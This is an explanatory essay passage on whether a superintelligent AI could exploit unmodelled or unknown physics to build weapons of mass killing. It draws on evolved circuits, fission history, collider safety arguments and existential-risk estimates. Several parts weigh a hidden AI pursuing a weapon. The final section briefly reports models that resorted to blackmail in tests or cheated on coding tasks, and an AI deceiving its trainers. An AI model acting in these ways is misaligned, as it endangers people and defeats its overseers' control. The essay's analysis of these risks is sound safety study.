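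The real oscillators also depended on unexpected details of their parts and surroundings. Replacing one oscillator's transistors with supposedly identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30 per cent. Some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to earth.

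Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had similarly developed its own sensor. In 1958 Gordon Pask put electrodes into a solution of ferrous sulphate, where threads of iron grew along the paths that carried the most current. He supplied more current whenever the device responded as he wanted. In about half a day, the device grew threads that could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one, although Pask had not designed any part of it to detect sound.

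"The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors" argues that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because a programmer would first have had to think of including radio waves from the computers. One of the oscillators did not work when the researchers simulated it with all the stray capacitance they expected. This work supports both the critics who say that an AI cannot discover unexpected effects by computing alone and the proponents, because a program that could test real circuits found effects its designers had not thought of.

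### How common are these surprises?

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 similar stories from the work of more than 50 researchers who use such programs. In some, the program achieved a high score in a way that defeated the purpose of the score. For example, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that moved quickly, and some grew tall and then fell over. In other cases, the program exploited a bug in the simulation, found a better solution than the researchers thought possible, or found one that also exists in nature.

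The collection is good evidence that these surprises happen in many laboratories, but it cannot show how often they happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose the best of 90 submissions. Most of the surprises also have little to do with undiscovered physics. For example, a creature that falls over is using gravity, which Sims had put into the simulation.

### Detectors that exist only on a computer

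Some recent designs have surprised experts even though the search program used only effects its programmers had included. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better ways to arrange the lasers and mirrors in a detector like LIGO. Ten mirrors and beam splitters (which divide a beam of light in two) can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, and each part has adjustable settings.

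They therefore gave their program, Urania, a grid filled with beam splitters and mirrors. Urania could effectively remove a mirror by making it almost perfectly transparent, so it could change the layout by adjusting a few hundred numbers. It improved about a thousand designs at a time and removed parts that made no difference. The search used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 170 years on one processor.

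Urania found at least 50 layouts that, according to the simulation, would be more sensitive than LIGO Voyager, a design for a future detector. The researchers first optimised Voyager's settings for the same signals, which made the comparison fairer. The largest gain was for signals from the aftermath of a collision between two neutron stars, for which the best layout was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. Such a detector could detect these events 4.1 times as far away, which means it would cover 4.1³ times as much space and should detect about 69 times as many of them.

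Krenn and colleagues then studied several of the layouts to learn why they worked. Most feed laser light into the two arms separately instead of splitting one beam between them. Some let the light push on mirrors weighing only 10 grams, which amplifies the signal. Physicists already knew that light exerts pressure and had used this effect in detector designs, but not in this arrangement. *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Caltech Experimental Gravity, which helped develop Urania, credits the designs with new physics ideas. It also says they use physics that "was always available", so they are new devices built from known effects.

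The search also exposed weaknesses in the simulation. When sensitivity was calculated at too few frequencies, Urania produced detectors that were extremely sensitive only at those frequencies. The researchers prevented this by using 100 frequencies. The original search had also left out thermal noise, the random motion of the mirror coatings. Some of the simplified designs would have had far too much of it, so the researchers had to optimise them again with longer spaces between the mirrors.

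Thompson's program tested every circuit on a real chip, which let it benefit from effects that nobody had modelled. Urania never tested a real detector, so an effect missing from its simulation could help or harm a design only by accident. Thermal noise was one such effect, and it did harm. An AI that designed a weapon entirely in simulation would face the same problem.

Urania's layouts are still proposals, and none of the reported gains comes from a working detector. Krenn and colleagues say that engineers still need to study how to control the layouts and how well they tolerate noise and lost light. A newer system from October 2026, described in *ADAPT for Science*, also scores its detector designs in a simulator. Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that physicists will need new tools to understand such designs.

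### Chips that people built and measured

Wireless chips contain tiny metal structures, such as antennas and filters, that guide high-frequency radio signals. Engineers usually build these structures from familiar shapes. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead trained a neural network to predict how any flat pattern of metal would transmit, reflect and radiate radio waves. An evolutionary program could then try a great many patterns without running a slow simulation of each one.

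The training data came from simulations, but the researchers also had the structures and a complete amplifier made in a commercial chip process, according to MathWorks, whose software they used. They made only a handful of the designs, and those worked. Sengupta has warned that the AI also produces faulty designs, so people still have to check them, Electronics For You reports. In 2025 he began leading a $10 million project to automate more of this work, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025).

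The metal patterns look random. The Engineer quotes Sengupta as saying, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He is describing people's inability to look at a pattern and say what each part is for, which is different from strong uncontainability. The known laws of electromagnetism still predict what the whole pattern will do, so an engineer who received the design from a stranger could find out by simulating it. The man with the air-conditioner blueprint could not have done this, because he did not know the relevant laws.

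Thompson's circuit is a better example of strong uncontainability. An expert who saw only the wiring would have had no reason to expect it to work, and a standard simulation would have wrongly confirmed her doubts because it leaves out part of how the chip behaves. A plan can therefore mislead experts without involving any unknown physical law. In this case, though, the expert could have discovered her mistake in a few seconds by loading the design onto the chip.

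### Unmodelled effects and unknown laws

An unmodelled effect is missing from a designer's calculations, while unknown physics is missing from everyone's theories. Stray capacitance and radio waves were unmodelled in these experiments, but physicists had understood both for generations. Nobody fully explained the timing in Thompson's circuit, but small charges in silicon could easily account for it, so it is weak evidence for an unknown law.

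Engineers normally leave some physical effects out of their designs. Thompson explains that designing his circuit on paper would require equations for the interactions between every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers avoid this by dividing a machine into parts and limiting how the parts can affect each other. Every conventional machine therefore leaves some of its possible behaviour unused, and a search on real hardware can explore that behaviour.

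In principle, such a search could also use an effect unknown to physics, because the search depends only on whether the score improves. But the effect has to occur in the apparatus, and five volts can give an electron only about 5 eV of energy, far below the energies at which physicists have already tested the known laws. A search through new materials is more likely to find an unknown effect.

The score also has to improve in small steps. Thompson's earlier experiments failed when he recorded only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, and Layzell had to reward noise before he could get an oscillator. Some important effects give no early signs. For example, a program that measured the electrical resistance of ceramics only at room temperature could miss that one of them becomes a superconductor at 93 kelvins.

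The number of trials matters too. Thompson's program needed about 5,000 rounds, each based on the results of the last. If every trial had taken a day instead of five seconds, the experiment would have taken nearly 14 years, even with all 50 circuits in each round tested at once. Thompson's program made changes at random. A superintelligence should need far fewer trials because it could use its knowledge of physics to choose them.

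A design that relies on unmodelled effects may not work anywhere else. When Thompson moved his best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and the program needed another 100 rounds to restore perfect performance. Heating the chip with a light bulb or cooling it by opening the laboratory windows also caused errors. The radio circuits needed computers nearby. Thompson proposed testing each design on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only reliable designs would score well. A weapon would need similar testing because it has to work far from the laboratory.

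## How could a newly found effect kill on a large scale?

Nuclear fission is the only clear case of a newly discovered physical effect that people turned into a weapon of mass killing within a few years. Its history also shows how much of that time people spent on ideas and how much on materials, factories and labour.

### From an idea to a bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. On 12 September 1933, Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he had the idea. If a nucleus released two neutrons whenever one struck it, those two could strike two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. Eighty doublings turn one reaction into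 about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard looked for several years for an element that behaved like this but did not find one. Hahn and Strassmann's experiment in December 1938 pointed to uranium, and within months physicists had confirmed that its nuclei release extra neutrons when they split. Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945.

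| Stage | Length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of a chain reaction to discovery of fission | 5 years 3 months | Nobody had recognised that uranium could split |
| Discovery of fission to first reactor | 4 years | Measurements, government decisions, purifying materials |
| First reactor to first bomb | 2 years 7 months | Building and running factories, designing the bomb |

Better thinking could have saved the most time before the discovery of fission. If physicists had followed up Noddack's suggestion in 1934, they could have discovered it about four years earlier.

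A capable AI might have shortened the next stage by a year or two. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb in 1939, but the United States did not begin a full-scale project until 1942, partly because many physicists thought a bomb would need tonnes of uranium. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that it would need far less of the right isotope. They needed only pen and paper, and someone could have done the calculation a year earlier.

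The last stage was mostly industrial. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars (Michael Nielsen, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2023) and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. More than 80 per cent of the money went to the sites in Tennessee and Washington state that produced the nuclear material. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, received about 4 per cent.

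If better thinking had eliminated the first stage and halved the second, the work would still have taken about four and a half years, because faster thinking does not speed up construction. A superintelligence might also have designed smaller factories, since later methods of producing the material use far less electricity, but it would have had to test its designs. When the first large reactor in Washington state started up in September 1944, it soon shut down because a fission product absorbed far more neutrons than anyone had measured. Engineers got it running again only because they had left room for extra fuel.

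Most Manhattan Project workers did not know what they were making. This supports the proponents' view that an AI could get people to build a weapon they don't understand. But a government paid those workers and guarded the sites, and Soviet spies still got in. An AI acting in secret would find it very hard to hide a project of that size.

### Why fission made a weapon and other discoveries did not

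Uranium already contained the energy, so the bomb-makers did not have to supply it. Once the reaction started, it grew on its own. Uranium also lasts for billions of years, so people could mine and collect it. Few other discoveries have had all three of these properties.

No particle discovered since 1945 has been used to kill on a large scale. Most of them decay almost immediately. Particles containing strange quarks, for example, last about a nanosecond or less (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*). Making an unstable particle takes at least as much energy as it releases when it decays, so these particles are not a source of energy. The antiproton, discovered in 1955, is stable and releases an enormous amount of energy for its mass when it meets ordinary matter. But antiprotons can't be mined, and all the antimatter CERN has ever made would power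 a light bulb for only a few minutes.

A short-lived particle could still be useful if it released energy stored in something else, as muons do. A muon can take an electron's place in a molecule of hydrogen, and because it is about 200 times heavier, it holds the two nuclei so close together that they fuse without heating. In 1956 Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley saw this happen and briefly thought they had solved the world's energy problems. But a muon lasts about two millionths of a second and sometimes gets stuck to the helium that fusion produces. In the best mixture of hydrogen isotopes, each muon causes about 150 fusions, which release about 2,600 MeV, but making the muon takes roughly 5,000 MeV.

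This is uncomfortably close, although muon fusion would still be a long way from a practical power source or a weapon. Physicists couldn't have known from general principles that it would fall short until they measured how often the muons got stuck.

Claims about hafnium failed for a different reason. Hafnium can store a lot of energy, but nobody has found a practical way to trigger its release. Some hafnium nuclei can stay in a high-energy state, called an isomer, with a half-life of 31 years. A gram of this isomer holds as much energy as about 300 kilograms of TNT, though it is extremely hard to make. In 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas and his colleagues reported that X-rays from a dental machine made the nuclei release their energy about 4 per cent faster than usual. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, became interested in a possible weapon. But in 2001 researchers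 at Argonne National Laboratory used a much more intense X-ray source and found no effect.

A superintelligence would probably have seen sooner that the hafnium claim was doubtful, but it could not have made a trigger if the nuclei do not allow one.

### Bostrom's easy nukes

Fission bombs are hard to make because the fissile material they need is hard to produce. In a thought experiment called "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. This method doesn't work, but Szilard could not have known in 1933 that no similarly easy method would.

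In Bostrom's story, Szilard discovers the method and has to keep it secret. If he doesn't tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, they may ignore him, and if he does, he reveals the secret. Even if the government banned research in nuclear physics, students would wonder why and some would work it out. Governments could try to confiscate glass, metal or batteries, but these are everywhere. Many cities would be destroyed, because a few of the millions of people able to destroy one would want to.

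Bostrom uses the story to introduce the vulnerable world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and global cooperation become far stronger. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

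The danger depends on how easy a weapon is to make and how much each one destroys. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if it took five moderately skilled people a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Ease of manufacture matters even more for an AI acting in secret than for a government. An effect that was easy to turn into a weapon would remove the need for the factories and most of the workers, which were the parts of the Manhattan Project that faster thinking could not replace.

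Energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. Nielsen points out that a one-kiloton explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same amount of electricity would cost

4.2 × 10¹² J ÷ 3.6 × 10⁶ J per kWh × $0.05 ≈ $58,000

He cites a cost estimate for a modern American bomb that works out to only about $8,000 per kiloton. The first bombs were expensive because their material was particularly hard to obtain, and no law of physics requires every weapon of similar power to depend on material that is as hard to get.

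### Are there dangerous recipes in nature?

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, cheap procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one. Nielsen thinks that people will probably discover one eventually if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would make the discovery happen sooner.

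His main reason is that the most destructive technologies looked impossible to people who did not know the relevant physics. Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser to two American presidents, said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, but his experience was with chemical explosives.

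Leahy's mistake is good evidence that expert intuition can fail, but weaker evidence that another such surprise exists, because the nuclear physicists working on the bomb had good reasons to expect it to work. A sceptic today would rely on measurements of nuclei, not just experience with explosives.

Nielsen also imagines a planet where a recipe for ruin would be easy to overlook. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out most fires, and its sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so someone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole surface alight.

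The laws of chemistry on this planet are the same as ours, and the danger comes as much from its sand as from those laws. So physicists could know every fundamental law and still have to examine what the world contains before ruling out a recipe for ruin. On Earth, lightning provides part of the evidence. It has struck for billions of years, so if an ordinary spark could set the air, the sea or bare rock on fire, it would have happened long ago.

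A material can also spread by copying its own structure. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a form of ice called ice-nine is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more of itself. Something similar happened in 1998 to ritonavir, an HIV drug, which began to crystallise in a previously unknown form that dissolved poorly. Tiny crystals of the new form seeded more of it, and for a time the manufacturer could not reliably make the old form.

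The new form spread because it was more stable than the old one. Ice-nine would likewise need to be more stable than liquid water at ordinary temperatures. Physicists have made about 20 forms of ice, and none meets this condition. Nielsen notes that the oceans have not frozen, which suggests that ice-nine would be hard to start by chance. But he adds that random motion produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, while someone who understood water could search for the dangerous ones.

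Destroying a city like Hiroshima takes the energy of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. A new material that stores only chemical energy cannot do that cheaply, because someone would have to make thousands of tonnes of it. A cheap method would have to release nuclear energy or start a process that spreads through material already in the environment. Physics rules out many proposals of both kinds, but there is no general proof that a cheap method is impossible. The absence of published methods is also weaker evidence than it seems that none exist, since a responsible physicist who found one might not publish it.

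### Making existing weapons more dangerous

A new effect could also cause mass deaths without being a weapon. In the Cold War, both superpowers kept nuclear missiles on submarines that were very hard to find, so neither could strike first without the other's submarines striking back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if some technology had made the submarines easy to track, early missile launches hard to detect and nuclear weapons easier to destroy on the ground. Whichever side struck first might have expected to survive, and each would have had reason to fear that the other would strike first.

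An emergent phenomenon might make a more sensitive submarine detector possible. The detector would contain almost no energy and would kill nobody itself, so the limits on the energy stored in materials would offer no protection. The harm would come from nuclear weapons, which are already understood and numbered about 70,000 in 1986, so this route requires no unknown source of energy. The discovery would still have to improve detection enough to overcome the noise and size of the ocean, and the other side could respond by changing its forces.

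### Could a bomb ignite the air?

An unknown effect might also kill people by accident. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists working on the American bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures never before seen on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei in the air release energy if they collide hard enough to react. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for more nitrogen to react, the explosion might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work, ordered calculations to check this.

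The calculations compared how fast reacting nitrogen heats the air with how fast the hot air loses energy through radiation from its fast-moving electrons. The reaction can spread only if the heating is faster. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, a 1946 report by three of the project's scientists concluded that the energy losses were always greater than the gains.

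They had not measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at such energies, so they chose values that exaggerated the danger, such as assuming that nuclei would react whenever they collided hard enough. Even then, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. This is a good way to handle an unmeasured quantity, because a more accurate value could only lower the estimated danger.

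The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, but bombs of that time could not heat enough air to the temperatures where it was narrowest. The scientists also wanted further work because their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data. By then, the first bomb test, in July 1945, had not ignited the atmosphere, as the earlier calculations had predicted.

### The reaction that nobody counted

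A later calculation underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb, which the United States exploded in the Pacific on 1 March 1954 in the Castle Bravo test. According to Bostrom, scientists had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times the prediction and about 1,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

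The bomb contained two kinds of lithium, and the scientists had assumed that only one of them would contribute to the explosion, but both did. The reaction they had left out followed known physical laws. Like the stray effects in Thompson's circuit, it made a difference as soon as someone tested a real device. A superintelligence might have caught the omission, but if it lacked a measurement of the reaction, it would have had to know that the measurement mattered.

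Bostrom imagines the same kind of mistake in the calculation that the first bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. He concludes that humanity was lucky the scientists were wrong about Castle Bravo and not about the first bomb. The comparison is fair as a warning that experts can be wrong, but the Castle Bravo scientists were trying to predict the yield accurately, whereas the others were trying to show that ignition could not happen and deliberately used pessimistic assumptions. Those assumptions make a dangerous mistake less likely, though they do not help if the whole argument has a hidden flaw.

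### Three fears about colliders

Physicists have studied accidental disasters most carefully for colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined three possible disasters.

Vacuum decay would be the worst case. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, just as a ball can rest in a hollow halfway down a hill. A violent enough collision might push a small region into a lower-energy state. The region would then expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether space is unstable in this way.

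A second fear concerns strange matter. Protons and neutrons contain two types of quark, up and down. Matter that also contained many strange quarks might be more stable than ordinary matter, and a small lump of it, called a strangelet, might convert the nuclei it touched into strange matter. For this to endanger the Earth, strange matter would have to be stable in large amounts, and small lumps would have to last long enough to meet other nuclei. A collider would also have to be able to make such lumps, and they would need a negative charge, because nuclei are positive and would repel a positive lump. Jaffe and colleagues considered each of these conditions unlikely.

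Ellis and colleagues, who reviewed the safety of the LHC for CERN, add that collisions between heavy nuclei are a poor place to look for strangelets, because the debris is hotter than a trillion degrees and a strangelet would probably fall apart in it. They compare forming a strangelet there to making an ice cube in a furnace.

The third fear is a black hole that swallows the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10²² times too weak to matter. Some theories with extra dimensions would make gravity much stronger at very short distances and might let the LHC produce tiny black holes. Theorists expect such black holes to disappear almost immediately by giving off radiation. Nobody has observed this radiation directly, so Ellis and colleagues also considered what would happen if the black holes lasted.

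### Nature has already done the experiment

A second argument that colliders are safe rests on observation rather than on theories about strangelets or black holes. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. These collisions are like those in a collider, so if they were dangerous, we should see the results. This gives a natural-experiment bound, which is a limit on how great a danger could be, given that nature has already produced the same conditions many times without disaster.

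Suppose each collision has a chance *p* of causing a disaster. The chance that *n* natural collisions cause none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If the probability *p* that a collision causes disaster were greater than 3/*n*, the chance of *n* natural collisions all being harmless would be below 5 per cent. So if *n* natural collisions have been harmless, the total risk from *m* similar collisions in a machine should be no more than about 3*m*/*n*.

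For the LHC, Ellis and colleagues first consider cosmic rays that have hit the Earth. A cosmic-ray proton that hits a proton at rest needs about 10¹⁷ eV to match a head-on LHC collision, because most of its energy goes into the forward motion of the debris. About 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least this energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two main detectors combined, so the formula gives a maximum risk of about 1 in 50,000.

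That would be far too high a risk of destroying the planet. The argument becomes strong when it includes the stars. Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic rays have repeated the LHC's entire programme about 10³¹ times across the visible universe. For vacuum decay at RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues use an estimate of 10⁴⁷ similar collisions in the part of the universe that could have affected us, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ in the machine. They leave out the factor of 3 and get a risk of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

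These figures assume that the natural collisions are similar to those in a collider. But a cosmic ray's debris usually flies onward at high speed, while a collider can leave a new object almost at rest. A fast strangelet might break up before it could do harm, and a fast black hole might pass straight through the Earth.

Ellis and colleagues answer this for black holes by looking at denser objects. A charged black hole would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun. A neutral one could escape both, but would stop inside some white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser, and quickly destroy them. Astronomers see many such stars old enough to have been hit many times.

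To assess the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues use the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it. Fast iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei in its surface about 10²⁸ times without turning it into strange matter. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, were less willing to rely on the Moon because strangelets made there might break up. They considered collisions in the space between stars, where some strangelets would be moving slowly enough when they formed to survive. Stars would later sweep them up and explode, but astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years.

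This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might decay before it reached a star but live long enough to reach other matter in a laboratory. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz concluded that RHIC was safe beyond reasonable doubt, but conceded that someone can always invent a special assumption to get around such an argument. Jaffe and colleagues reply that inventing a gap in the evidence doesn't make a dangerous strangelet more likely.

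### Would we be here to notice?

The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that nobody lives on a destroyed planet. Even if disaster struck most planets every 10,000 years, anyone asking how common such disasters are would be on a planet that had survived by luck.

This problem mostly doesn't apply to the Moon, the other planets and the stars, since we could still be here to see that they had been destroyed. It does apply to vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at almost the speed of light would give no warning. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore use the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay destroys regions of space at random, with an average survival time of *τ*, the share of regions still intact at time *t* is e^(−*t*/*τ*). When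 *τ* is short, hardly any regions last until late, so most observers should live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that *τ* is long.

They compared this prediction with estimates of when habitable planets formed and concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that *τ* is more than 1.1 billion years. They took from the RHIC review the figure that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders, which gave a maximum risk from colliders of about 10⁻¹² a year.

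The physicist Adrian Kent found a mistake in the first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, explains that a black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. A late-forming planet would then have the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as an early one, so we could not infer the risk from its formation date. Vacuum decay is different because it could ruin a region before any planets formed there. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent in the revised paper, which uses the formation date for vacuum decay and the survival of other planets and stars for the other dangers.

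Kent also rejects the figure of 10⁻¹². On the most cautious assumptions in the RHIC review, the natural disasters would be only 10 times as frequent as those from colliders, not 1,000, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. He argues that even 10⁻¹² is not reassuringly small when the possible loss includes all future generations. His criticism of the estimate is sound, but both figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero.

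### Arrangements that nature never makes

Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not cover dangers that exist only because of new technology. A limit based on natural experiments applies only to events that nature has repeated, so it does not rule out danger from new arrangements that a designer could look for.

Vacuum decay is an example even within particle physics. In *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, Strumia (2023) finds that a collision between two particles is extremely unlikely to trigger it at any energy, because that would take around 1,000 Higgs bosons in the same place. Cosmic rays have often collided in pairs without harm, but he estimates that about 1,000 have never collided at once at the energies required, so their record does not show that such a collision would be safe. Strumia describes producing one artificially as futuristic and unrealistic, and more accurate measurements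 might show that the vacuum is stable.

Laboratories create other extreme conditions. Physicists have cooled atoms to less than a billionth of a kelvin, far colder than any known natural place, and a computer chip is an arrangement of silicon that would never form by itself. We can't use cosmic rays to predict what such systems might do. The limit on stored energy is a better reason to think most of them couldn't kill on a large scale, since cold atoms and chips contain too little energy to destroy a city. That reasoning fails when an arrangement releases energy from nuclei or sets off a change in the material around it.

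Uranium shows that natural experiments can be misleading. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had worked as natural nuclear reactors almost two billion years ago. A larger share of natural uranium was then the kind that splits easily, and groundwater helped keep the chain reaction going. The reactors ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years, at an average power of about 100 kilowatts, and never exploded. Someone who knew only about Oklo could have concluded from this long record that chain reactions in uranium were harmless.

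## How much should a danger nobody can describe count?

Any list of dangerous technologies leaves out those that nobody has thought of yet. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of a range of causes, including unforeseen ones, would lead to an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. By this he meant human extinction, or a collapse or dystopia from which humanity would never recover. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he put the chance at about 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers, about 1 in 10 for AI with goals that conflict with ours, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

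Ord offered these figures as personal judgements, each of which could easily be three times too high or too low. For unforeseen dangers, that means a range of about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. That range seems too narrow for a danger nobody can describe, and it is hard to see what evidence would rule out 1 in 1,000.

History gives some support for a figure that isn't tiny. A list of man-made threats to humanity written in 1920 would probably have left out nuclear weapons, although H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. It would also have left out engineered viruses, since nobody knew what genes were made of. But neither has destroyed civilisation so far, so these examples are evidence that people fail to foresee dangers, but they can't be used to estimate how often unforeseen dangers are fatal.

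Ord's figure is also broader than the risk from new physics, since it covers every kind of unforeseen danger, including biological and social ones. If an AI invented an unknown weapon and used it, the disaster might instead belong under his 1 in 10 for AI, because he did not say exactly what that estimate includes. *The Precipice revisited* (Ord 2024) updated his account of climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but not of unforeseen dangers. Ord has since told The Generalist that he still puts the total risk at about one in six.

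### Looking for surprises on purpose

People might find an unforeseen danger by accident, but an AI that wanted a weapon would search for one. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that this is a reason to give unknown possibilities more weight. The true laws of physics may offer some opportunities that are better than we expect and some that are worse. His example of a bad one is a financial contract that costs a penny but can lose a quadrillion dollars. A superintelligence would use the good opportunities and ignore the bad ones, so ignorance about what is possible should generally raise our estimate of what it can achieve.

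Suppose an AI has a plan based on known physics and can also explore 100 unknown possibilities, each with a 1 per cent chance of giving it a better plan. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

If none does, the AI still has its original plan. But these numbers are invented, and the result depends entirely on them. If each possibility had a one-in-a-million chance of being better, the total chance would be only 0.01 per cent.

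The AI also has to recognise which possibilities are good. The hafnium trigger looked promising until other researchers tested it. An AI that ranked hundreds of untested ideas and chose the most promising would tend to pick one it had overestimated, because overestimating an idea moves it up the ranking. So how much the AI gains from searching depends partly on whether it can run experiments.

Yudkowsky is cautious about this argument. He accepts that even if today's physics is wrong somewhere, it is not necessarily likely to be wrong in any particular way, and that new discoveries can rule out possibilities as well as add them. Physicists in the 19th century, for example, did not know that nothing can travel faster than light. He also points out that the world is not full of time travellers, which is evidence that even a superintelligence could not travel back to our time.

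His greater worry is that nobody could ever refute the argument. If people would believe in powerful unknown opportunities whether or not any existed, their belief would not be evidence for them. He says he is not sure how people should argue about this so that they could find out if there were no such opportunities. He therefore puts the argument last among his reasons for expecting AI to become powerful very quickly, and intends the others to be sufficient without it.

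### Can anyone refute it?

A single discovery could prove that there is a usable effect nobody knows about, but no search could completely disprove it. This is much the same problem that Brooks has with magic-like technology. However, a search that finds nothing can still make the claim less likely. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that such an effect exists, and you carry out a search that would find half of all such effects. If the search fails, Bayes' rule lowers the chance to

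(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3

Physicists have done something like this with colliders and searches for rare particles. We can therefore ask someone who believes in an unknown effect where it could still be undetected, and they should become less confident as searches rule out more of those places.

The best-known recent version of the complaint is mainly about a different part of the argument, the claim that AI trained with current methods will develop alien goals. Writing for their AI company, Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They agree that demanding to see a hostile superintelligence first would be unreasonable, but they say that a theory which predicts nothing testable about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".

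Barnett and colleagues compare current chatbots to a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence about existing systems, such as models that resorted to blackmail in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is human rather than alien. This reply weakens their own charge, because evidence about current models can count against a theory only if the theory makes predictions about those models.

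Their complaint concerns the fifth step of the argument, the motive. It is easier to say what would count as evidence about the second step, that an AI could find an unknown effect. That step would look more plausible if new models needed fewer and fewer experiments to work out the altered laws in hidden-law tests, and less plausible if they stopped improving.

One reader, replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that logical arguments are evidence too, so a description of how a future AI might deceive its trainers is a reason for concern even if today's models can't do it. This is fair, but it helps less with unknown physics, because nobody can explain step by step how an unknown effect would work, as the reader can with deception.

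Data on past harm do not settle the matter either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a forecast based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction. But that forecast would describe current technology, and people are worried about future technology.

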